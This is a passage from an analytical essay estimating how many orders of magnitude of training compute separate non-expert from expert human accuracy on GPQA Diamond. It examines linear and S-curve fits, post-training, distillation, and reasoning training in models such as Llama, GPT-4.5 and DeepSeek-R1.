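W needs only the slope, but a crossing point also needs a starting point. The natural choice is 25% at 10²⁴ FLOP, where scores start to rise above chance. For training compute C, the line is then

accuracy = 25 + 12 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴)

The non-experts' 34% is 9 points above chance, or 0.75 orders of magnitude along the line, so the line reaches their score at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure is reasonable because models trained with between 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP scored on both sides of 34%, and 6 × 10²⁴ is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

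The experts' 65% is 40 points above chance. The fitted line rises that much over 3.3 orders of magnitude of compute, so it reaches 65% at about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table compares this figure with models that reached 65% in early 2025.

| Model | Diamond score (%) | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times too high the line's figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 74.2 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4 | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 4 to 18 |
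| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 67.4 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (base model's compute) | 71.7 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 650 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |

The last column understates how far off the line is, because all five models scored above 65%. Grok 3 scored 74.2%, which on the fitted line corresponds to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 27 times the compute xAI used to train it.

The miss is also large in calendar time. Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model in the earlier data, came out in July 2024. If training runs had grown fivefold a year from there, they would have reached the line's figure of 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2027. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates only that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, about a twentieth of the line's figure.

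The error comes from extending Denain's line far beyond the scores it was based on. The fit can still describe the models it covered well. Denain summarised existing data and did not offer the rate as a forecast.

### Why the line missed

A straight line is the wrong shape for a test score, which can't rise for ever. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve instead, rising slowly near chance, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. Zhang and colleagues compared such curves with a more flexible kind and found that they fitted GPQA Diamond scores about equally well. Taking 25% as the floor and 95% as the ceiling, and writing x for log₁₀ C, the curve is

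accuracy = 25 + 70 / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

Here m sets the midpoint and s sets the steepness. If the curve agrees with Denain's line at 34% and at 51%, the score of Llama 3.1-405B, it reaches 65% at about 10²⁷ FLOP, and W falls from 2.6 to 2.2. This is half the compute at which the line reaches 65%, but still twice Grok 3's compute and about 30 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

A larger problem is that nearly all the points were far below the expert line. In the earlier data, 14 models had at least 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and 13 of them scored 45% or less. Curves that agree closely over that range can reach 65% at very different amounts of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the S-curve.

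The line is also fitted to models from both strong and weak developers, so it describes typical models, while the first models to reach 65% came from the leading developers. If the line keeps the same slope but starts from Llama 3.1-405B's 51% instead of from chance, it reaches expert accuracy at 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This change alone lowers the original estimate by three quarters, to near Grok 3's compute.

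The models' dates matter because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given score, which Epoch AI describes as shifting the whole curve to the left. A chart covering two years of releases therefore contains points from several curves, and the curve keeps shifting after the last point. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the crossing point would fall by a further factor of nearly 3, to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over the seven months from Llama 3.1-405B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

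This corrected compute figure is within the range for GPT-4.5 and between the figures for Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is still far above the compute of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, whose scores owe much to reasoning training and to learning from a larger model. The corrections also rely on information that became available only after the prediction, so they are more useful for explaining its error than they would have been for preventing it.

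### Measuring the width within one developer's models

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in data, staff and methods. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are the obvious pair, with a W of 0.8 to 1.4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) confirms GPT-4.5's GPQA score of 71.4%. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts the increase in training compute from GPT-4 at tenfold, which gives a W of 1.

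At a tenfold increase in compute, the score rose 38 points, three times Denain's rate. OpenAI credits the model's improvement to better architecture and optimisation as well as more compute and data.

Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Across all the models, compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Ho and colleagues therefore measured how ability rises with compute within a family of models that share the same data and algorithms, where compute is the main thing that varies. They attributed the progress over time that compute didn't explain to better methods, which led to the estimate of sixfold a year.

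At that rate, progress over the 20 months between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Adding this to the actual increase in compute gives a W of 2.1 to 2.7 for a developer who kept GPT-4's methods. This is close to the 2.6 from Denain's slope, but the agreement is weak evidence because Ho and colleagues' estimates of yearly progress range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, which would put W anywhere from 0.8 to 4.3.

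Most of that uncertainty comes from the slope within families. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families, all Meta's Llama models. Compute raised ability much less in the Llama 3.1 family than in the two earlier ones, and they could not explain why.

A more direct check using their ability scores gives a smaller width. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At the slopes of the three Llama families, that difference corresponds to between 1.1 and 1.8 orders of magnitude of compute. The scale covers many kinds of task, so the width may be smaller because OpenAI's models improved more on GPQA than on other tests.

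Comparing Llama 3.1-8B with Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released on the same day, is another way to hold methods fixed. If the smaller model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, Epoch AI's figure for its predecessor of the same size, the two models' training compute differs by 1.7 orders of magnitude. Meta's GPQA scores for them, 32.8% and 51.1%, imply a rise of 10.6 points per tenfold increase in compute and a W of 2.9. Epoch AI's scores, 25% and 51%, imply 15.1 points and a W of 2.1. The testing method alone changes W by 0.8, or nearly an order of magnitude of compute. Both widths also assume that the trend continues from 51% to 65%, a score no Llama 3 model reached.

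In tmychow's comparison, GPT-4.5's benchmark results were on or above a trend extrapolated from eight smaller Llama 3 models. This is some evidence that larger pretraining kept improving benchmark results, though the comparison no longer keeps the developer fixed, since the Llama models are Meta's and GPT-4.5 is OpenAI's.

### Measuring the width among models of one year

Restricting the chart to one year keeps the date roughly the same while letting the developer vary. Epoch AI's earlier table has 13 models from 2024 with at least 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. A straight line fitted to them rises 5.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Denain's rate. At that rate, W is 5.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 400,000.

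That slope has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the data are compatible with both a slope of zero and Denain's 12. The slope is low mainly because DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 42% and 43% with very little compute, which raises the left end of the line. Without them, the slope is 11.4 points and W is 2.7. There is no good reason to leave them out, since their compute is better documented than that of many of the other models.

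The models' release dates affect the fit. Adding GPT-4, from 2023, to the 13 models lowers the slope to 3.9 points and raises W to 8, because GPT-4 used more compute than all but one of the 2024 models but scored only 33%. Mixing dates can also bias the slope upwards when the newer models are also the larger ones, because the slope then includes gains from better methods as well as from compute.

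A chart of leading models from 2025 can't show how much compute separates the non-expert line from the expert line, because it has many points near the expert line but few near the non-expert line. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 3 both scored above 65%, although Grok 3 used about 200 times as much compute.

### Measuring the width between the cheapest models

The remaining approach uses the model that reached each line with the least compute. Among the models with usable figures, these are DeepSeek-V2 at the lower line (1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and Llama 4 Maverick at the upper line (2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP), which gives a W of only 0.3. Using DeepSeek-R1's base model as the upper point gives 0.5. Maverick's figure excludes the compute used to train Behemoth, the larger model it learned from, and including that compute would raise W to about 1.7.

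This method is sensitive to errors because it selects extreme cases. If someone has underestimated a model's compute, that model is more likely to be selected. But DeepSeek-V2's result may not be a fluke. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. For GPQA at 10²⁴ FLOP, they got 42%, the same as DeepSeek-V2. Their figure comes from a public leaderboard's version of GPQA, so it isn't directly comparable with Diamond scores, but it suggests that the best models reach the non-expert line with less compute than Denain's line implies.

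The lowest-compute models also come from different dates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracked the least compute any model needed to reach each of several levels of ability. It found that this amount fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. Overall, its author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

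DeepSeek-R1 came out eight months after DeepSeek-V2. Progress at 20 times a year would account for 0.9 orders of magnitude over that period, so with unchanged methods W would be about 1.4 rather than 0.5. The interval of 2 to 200 times a year gives a W of 0.7 to 2.1.

Zhang and colleagues found much less change. Among open-weight models released from mid-2024 to early 2025, the boundary they fitted to one period's GPQA scores still held in the next. Most of these were modified versions of a few small and medium-sized models, whereas MIRI's analysis followed record-setting models and included reasoning models. Both results can be right, but they imply very different corrections for the date.

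### How far the readings disagree

| Method | Compute ratio | W (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Denain's slope, 34% to 65% | 400 | 2.6 |
| Denain's slope, 34% to 74% | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, actual compute | 6 to 27 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, adjusted for better methods at sixfold a year | 110 to 530 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 family, extended to 65% | 110 to 830 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
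| Models from 2024 | 430,000 | 5.6 |
| Models from 2024 without DeepSeek's | 540 | 2.7 |
| Cheapest model at each line | 2 to 3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

If compute grows fivefold a year, the smallest width would take about six months to cross and the largest about eight years. Better data would narrow this range but not eliminate it, because the comparisons differ in how much of the progress they attribute to better methods rather than to more compute.

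Davidson's calculation of takeoff speed requires the width of the human range in effective compute, with methods either held fixed or counted separately. The closest estimates, from the adjusted GPT-4 comparison and the Llama 3.1 family, suggest a width of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. The first depends on a very uncertain rate of progress, and the second depends on extending a trend past its last point, the same step that made Denain's line inaccurate.

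## How post-training and distillation raise scores at the same compute

In 2024 Meta released three versions of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each scored higher on GPQA than the one before, although estimated training compute hardly changed. On a chart of scores against compute, the three points are almost directly above one another, so a curve through them doesn't show what improved.

### Three releases of Llama 70B

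In its first runs, Epoch AI measured GPQA accuracies of 38% for Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, and 45% for Llama 3.1 70B, released in July. It estimates that each model took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December, scored 50% in Vals AI's test.

A rise like this can be converted into compute by asking how much more pretraining would have produced it. The answer is called the compute-equivalent gain. At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a rise of Δ points gives

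compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Δ/12)

The 12 points from 38% to 50% are therefore worth a tenfold increase in pretraining.

That figure is probably too high, because it combines results from two testers. Even the first two scores are not strictly comparable, since Epoch AI ran the models through different hosting companies and with different sampling settings. The 7-point difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Later results are more consistent. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* page gives 41% for the April model, and its *Llama 3.3 70B* page gives 44% for the July model and 47% for the December one. The total rise is then 6 points, equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about 3.

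The table also shows Meta's own scores and those of the much larger Llama 3.1-405B. Meta labels its April score simply "GPQA", so it may not come from the Diamond set.

| Model | Epoch AI, first runs | Epoch AI, later results | Vals AI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 38 | 41 | – | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 44 | – | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 47 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 51 | 51 | – | 49.0 |

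Meta describes nearly the same pretraining for all three 70B models. Its notes in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct* list over 15 trillion tokens of text and a cutoff of December 2023. Its notes reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* and NVIDIA's *llama-3.3-70b-instruct* give about the same amount and the same cutoff. Meta reports 6.4 million chip-hours for Llama 3 70B and 7.0 million for Llama 3.3 70B. At Denain's rate, that increase would raise the GPQA score by half a point.

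Llama 3.3 probably had no separate pretraining. Its notes give a total of 39.3 million chip-hours but list only one model, at 7.0 million. The notes for Llama 3.1 give the same total, so Meta seems to have reused both the figure and the pretrained model.

Between April and July, Meta extended the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, which took a further stage of pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta also used the new 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. For the December release, Meta reports over 25 million synthetic (model-written) examples. *Llama 3.3 70B*, a blog post from Groq, a chip company that offers the model to its customers, credits the improvement to new post-training techniques.

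The step from July to December is therefore the better test of post-training alone. It added 3 points in Epoch AI's results and 2.5 in Meta's, about the gain expected from multiplying training compute by 1.6 to 1.8. The 405B model used 4.8 times as much compute as the 70B one and scored 7 points higher in Epoch AI's results. Post-training closed nearly half of that gap in less than five months.

More post-training does not always raise scores. Hermes 2 Theta, Nous Research's version of Llama 3 70B, scored 37% in Epoch AI's first runs, while Meta's version scored 38%.

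Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved much more. Epoch AI measured 45% for the February 2024 version and 58% for the September version, with the same prompt and sampling settings. The 13-point rise is over three times its standard error and equals the gain from a twelvefold increase in compute. However, it is weaker evidence about post-training because neither version has a compute estimate, and Google may have done more pretraining in between.

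### How the extra training raises a science score

A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. After an exam question it may write another exam question, or it may answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, in which they show the model many requests with good replies and adjust its parameters to make those replies more likely.

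Meta did this in several rounds. In each, the current model wrote several replies to a request, a second model scored them, and the best ones became new training examples. Meta then trained the model on pairs of replies, one better than the other, to make it more likely to write replies like the better one.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta used step-by-step solutions written by Llama 3 itself to improve the model's reasoning. Llama 3 wrote several solutions to each problem, and Meta kept those that reached the right answer. Llama 3 then checked whether the working was valid, and models trained to judge individual steps removed solutions that contained a bad one. Meta also showed Llama 3 its wrong solutions and asked it to correct them.

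This procedure makes the model more likely to use knowledge it already has, but doesn't teach it new facts about chemistry. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of five. The filter discards the four failures, and training on the success makes the model more likely to use the same approach next time.

The filter needs information from outside the model, such as a known answer. Meta found that training the 405B model on its own programming examples didn't help and could make it worse. Meta solved this by running the programs and showing the model which ones failed.

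Meta's results are consistent with larger pretraining mainly adding knowledge and post-training mainly improving its use. From Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, the score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 68% to 77%, according to the notes reproduced by NVIDIA. Both models scored 86.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in school and university subjects. The GPQA score, which depends on both knowledge and reasoning, rose by 2.5 points. Llama 3.1 405B scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B in mathematics (73.8%) but higher on MMLU (88.6%).

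The other comparison is between Llama 2-70B, from 2023, and the much smaller Llama 3-8B, from 2024. They used similar amounts of training compute, about 8 × 10²³ and 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Before post-training, Llama 2-70B did slightly better on tests of knowledge. Meta's notes on Hugging Face give it 69.7% on MMLU, against 66.6% for Llama 3-8B, and it was 9 points ahead on a trivia test. After post-training, Llama 2-70B scored 21.0% on GPQA, while Llama 3-8B scored 34.2%, the same as the human non-experts.

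A 13-point gap would normally correspond to more than a tenfold difference in compute. Much of this gap must come from how well the two models give their answers, since 21% is below chance and Llama 2-70B's MMLU score also fell by 17 points after post-training. With Epoch AI's prompt, the older model scores 25% and the newer one 30%, a gap of only 5 points. Part of the rise on a chart that starts with models from 2023 is therefore improvement in test-taking.

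Developers can also add knowledge with little extra compute by choosing better text. Meta used classifiers to select high-quality web pages, and gave extra weight to good mathematics and code at the end of pretraining. In one experiment, it used the practice problems from two mathematics tests in this last stage. The 8B model's results on new problems from the same tests improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the 405B model hardly improved. Small models have more to gain from such data, which again makes the curve look flatter than it would if every model had the same data.

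### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Synthetic examples can bring in new knowledge when a stronger model writes them. This is called distillation, and it trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. If the developer has access to the teacher's internal probabilities, the student can also learn to match those. They cover every possible next word, so they provide much more information than the one word that appears in the text.

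NVIDIA used the first method for its Llama-Nemotron models. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote several answers to general requests, including its reasoning, and another model selected the best. NVIDIA paired these with short answers from Llama models so that users could switch the reasoning on or off. One resulting model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super, scored 62.4% on Vals AI's list with reasoning on and 47.7% with it off. NVIDIA built it from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 50.0%. The model seems to have learned mainly how to work through problems, since learning mainly facts from DeepSeek-R1 would probably have improved its score in both settings.

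Distillation makes it unclear what number belongs on the horizontal axis. Having a teacher write examples is cheap. Suppose Llama 3.1-405B had written all 25 million synthetic examples for Llama 3.3, at an average of 1,000 tokens each. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

2 × 405 billion × 25 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

This is 0.3% of the 70B model's training compute. Even if Meta had discarded nine examples for each one it kept, the share would be under 3%. But training the teacher took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times as much as training the student.

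The table shows how much the choice matters. It lists DeepSeek-R1 with the training compute of its base model, an unconfirmed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also includes two of the several small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, one built on Llama 3.1-8B and the other on Llama 3.3 70B. The scores for these two models are commonly cited but unconfirmed.

| Student | Teacher | Diamond score (%) | Student's compute (FLOP) | With teacher's compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
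|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Behemoth | 67 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1-405B | 44 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49 (unconfirmed) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 65 (unconfirmed) | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super, reasoning on | DeepSeek-R1 | 62 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |

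Maverick matched the original experts' accuracy with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2.6 times GPT-4's if Behemoth's compute is included. Whether to count the larger model's compute is also a question for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Flash scored 41% in May 2024 and 49% in September. Epoch AI notes that, because of the distillation, Flash's training "implicitly includes" Pro's compute, but it has no compute estimate for either model.

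Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. For a company that already has a good teacher, or can download one, the student's own compute is close to the total it will need. An estimate of how much compute it took to reach expert accuracy in the first place has to include the teacher's compute, because the student would not exist without the teacher.

Adding the teacher's full compute to every student counts the same training more than once. DeepSeek trained R1 only once, but that training appears in three rows of the table. Earlier models may also need to be included. DeepSeek built its distilled 70B model on Llama 3.3, so if Llama 3.1-405B helped to train Llama 3.3, the 405B model's compute belongs in the total too. That would bring the total to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the student's own compute.

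The safest way to estimate the width of the human range is to leave distilled models out of the crossing points, or at least to show the width both with and without them. This is difficult because developers often don't disclose whether a model was distilled.

### Small open models above the expert lines

By 2026, models small enough to run on a single powerful computer had outscored the human experts. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B scores 68.9% on Vals AI's list, above the original experts' 65% and about level with the experts OpenAI recruited. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scores 88.9%, above the 81.2% the original experts got on the Diamond questions. Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has the same number of parameters as the Qwen model, scored 35% in 2024.

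The size of the Qwen model limits how much training compute it can plausibly have used. To use as much training compute as GPT-4, a model with 27 billion parameters would need

2.1 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 27 billion) ≈ 130 trillion tokens

That is more than eight times the text Meta used for Llama 3. If the model were pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, a figure assumed only for comparison, that would take 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute used for GPT-4. On Denain's line, a score of 88.9% corresponds to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the compute of the largest known training run.

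Better pretraining and post-training explain only part of these scores. Both models also write at length before they answer, averaging about 23,000 tokens per question for GPT OSS 20B and 17,000 for Qwen 3.8 27B. They may also have learned from larger models, or their training data may have included GPQA questions.

### How fast the compute needed for a given score falls

Several researchers have tried to express all such improvements as a yearly rate. Their estimates range from a factor of less than 2 to about 60, largely because the researchers measured different things.

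| What the estimate follows | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|
| Improvements to the core learning method since 2018 | About 1.3-fold |
| Compute to reach a set level of performance, an older Epoch AI estimate | About 2.8-fold |
| The most capable models, without distilled ones | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| The most efficient models, without distilled ones | About 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| The least compute any model needed for each level of ability, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

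The lowest figure comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models. The figure covers only changes to the network and how it learns, excluding the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The essay treats better data, distillation, and reasoning and other new kinds of training separately.

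The essay also criticises Epoch AI's older estimate that the required compute halves every eight months, because some inventions help large models more than small ones. If the transformer cuts the required compute by a factor of 10 at one scale and 100 at a larger one, a developer who only trains bigger transformers will appear to have made a further tenfold improvement without inventing anything. The objection has some force, since Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress may depend on scale and that they lack the data to test this.

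Their estimates, sixfold for the most capable models and ninefold for the most efficient, exclude distilled models because a student model's training compute is a poor measure of the total compute needed to produce its abilities. MIRI's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold includes them. It also measures catching up, which is easier than going first because a developer that follows can learn from the leader's outputs and already knows that the result is possible.

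Counting a teacher model's training compute can greatly change estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given GPQA score is falling, as two Llama models show. By Meta's scores, Llama 3.3 70B matched Llama 3.1-405B on GPQA four and a half months later with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 60 in a year. But if the 405B model was one of Llama 3.3's teachers and its compute is counted, the total for Llama 3.3 is larger than for the 405B model, and there is no reduction. By Epoch AI's scores, Llama 3.3 didn't quite match the 405B model.

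Distillation may also have affected the estimates meant to exclude it. Of the three Llama families Ho and colleagues used, the two older ones imply a yearly fall of four- to fivefold, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, because its larger models outscored its smaller ones by less. To the researchers' knowledge, Meta had not distilled the smaller models.

Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models. It reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that the 8B and 70B models got significantly better at programming when they trained on data generated by a larger model. Improvements like these would raise the left end of the family's curve and make compute look less useful than it was.

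Distillation probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Llama 3.1 and the older families. To do so, it would have to have raised the 8B model's score by about 0.28 points on Ho and colleagues' ability scale, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Even a smaller boost would mean that the width of 2.1 to 2.9 orders of magnitude calculated from the Llama 3.1 family is somewhat too large.

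## What reasoning training and longer thinking do to the compute axis

DeepSeek-R1 scored more than twice as high on GPQA as GPT-4, with about a sixth of the training compute. Better data and ordinary post-training account for some of the improvement, but DeepSeek also trained R1 to work through a problem at length before answering, an advantage no Llama 3 model had. This training took little compute compared with pretraining, and the training-compute axis doesn't include the extra computation needed to produce long answers.

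### How reasoning training works

DeepSeek describes its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a freshly pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. The program rewarded an attempt for reaching the right answer and for following a required layout, and ignored the quality of the working in between. It then compared each attempt with the whole group of 16:

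advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose right attempts earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The right attempts then have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

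DeepSeek first used this method alone to train a model called R1-Zero. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, though DeepSeek had not told it to write more, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Attempts that included checks or a second approach were presumably right more often, so training made such attempts more common. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 16% to 78%.

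Some of the benefit on GPQA may come from practice at the same kind of test. DeepSeek's training problems included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them in chemistry. The company removed training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but it acknowledges that reworded copies could remain and may have affected results on tests released before 2024, which include GPQA.

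DeepSeek's published settings imply that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took at most about 2% as many operations as pretraining. It ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to twice that afterwards. Even if every attempt had reached the limit, the total would be 0.21 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in pretraining. Each token took somewhat more compute than in pretraining, because the model had to write it (about two operations per parameter) before learning from it (about six).

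The effect on inference compute is much larger. On a set of mathematics problems from 2024 competitions, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of working on average, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens in all. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so an average answer took

2 × 37 billion × 8,793 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

About five billion answers of that length would take as much computation as pretraining the model. One GPQA run therefore adds a trivial amount, but a company that serves many users needs the extra computation for every question.

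### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek is the best case for measuring what reasoning training adds, because it published the chip time used to train both its ordinary model and its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) confirms the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens behind the usual compute estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows the chip time for each stage and the Diamond scores DeepSeek reported.

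| Stage | Chip-hours | Diamond score afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of V3-Base | 2,664,000 | Not reported |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | Not reported |
| Ordinary post-training, giving V3 | 5,000 | 59.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on V3-Base, giving R1-Zero | 101,000 | 75.8 |
| Example writing and further training, giving R1 | 46,000 | 71.5 |

R1 needed the last two stages because DeepSeek used R1-Zero to write some of R1's training examples. Together they took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the time spent on V3-Base. If the chips ran as fast as they did in pretraining, the two stages used about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which brings R1's total to 3.5 × 10²⁴.

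Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a higher estimate for the reasoning training, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of the pretraining compute. That figure assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens, nearly ten times the most that R1-Zero could have generated under DeepSeek's limits. R1's later training took less than half as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's, too few to account for the difference. The lower figure is more believable, but the choice hardly matters on a logarithmic chart, where adding 5% moves a point 0.02 orders of magnitude to the right and adding 18% moves it 0.07.

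With that small move along the compute axis, R1 scored 12 points higher than V3, and R1-Zero scored 17 points higher. At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, matching those gains through pretraining would take 11 and 25 times as much compute. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero because DeepSeek added training stages to make it more useful for general tasks and more readable, since R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. After the first of those stages, the GPQA score had fallen to 66%, and later training recovered about half of the loss.

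V3 is a flawed baseline for this comparison. In post-training, DeepSeek trained it on worked solutions from an earlier model in the R1 series, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. Without those solutions, it would probably have scored further below R1.

R1 scored slightly higher than the experts OpenAI recruited, while GPT-4, trained with six times R1's total compute, had only matched the non-experts. DeepSeek still reports that human experts outperform R1, so it must be comparing R1 with one of the higher human accuracies.

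The base model still matters when reinforcement learning is applied. DeepSeek applied it to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 55%, far below R1-Zero's 76%. Pretraining compute may not explain the gap. If the Qwen model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, like the larger version, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than that of V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. But V3-Base has twenty times as many total parameters, 671 billion, and its training data was probably more suitable.

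An experiment with chess-playing models isolates the effect of pretraining better. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models of ten sizes with pretraining budgets that varied a thousandfold. After the same fine-tuning on chess puzzles, models of a given size did better the more pretraining they had. The models are tiny and the task is narrow, but the result suggests that reasoning training raises the compute curve without flattening it.

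### The compute-equivalent gain of reasoning

Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning separately for individual developers rather than relying on a general slope. For OpenAI, it fitted an S-curve to the GPT series' GPQA scores against training compute. It then found the training compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, a reasoning model, and divided that compute by GPT-4o's, the ordinary model from which OpenAI probably built o1.

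The middle step runs the S-curve backwards. With chance at 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a score of A corresponds to

log₁₀ C = m + (1/s) × ln((A − 25) / (95 − A))

where m sets the curve's midpoint and s its steepness. As A approaches 95, the required compute goes to infinity. The method therefore can't say anything useful about today's best models, which score at or near the ceiling.

For o1 on GPQA, the multiplier was about 9. Epoch AI assumes that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so matching o1 by pretraining alone would have taken roughly 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5 probably used about that much and scored 71%, close to o1-preview and a little below o1. This is reassuring but not an independent check, because the series of models Epoch AI used for the curve includes GPT-4.5.

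Denain's slope gives a very different answer. Epoch AI measured about 49% for the first two versions of GPT-4o and 70% for o1-preview. The gain would be

10^((70 − 49)/12) = 10^1.75 ≈ 56

o1-preview was the weaker version of o1, yet this figure is six times Epoch AI's estimate for o1 itself. To turn the same 21-point rise into a ninefold gain, the curve would have to rise by 22 points per tenfold increase in compute. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, scores rose by about 38 points for roughly ten times the compute, and at that rate o1-preview's gain would be only about 4. The size of the gain thus depends heavily on how much one thinks ordinary pretraining would have achieved.

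Epoch AI applied the same method to Anthropic's models, comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains across GPQA and two mathematics tests were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. This comparison assumes that the newer model differs from the older one only in its reasoning training. The assumption is plausible because Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of its predecessor, but the upgrade may have included other improvements.

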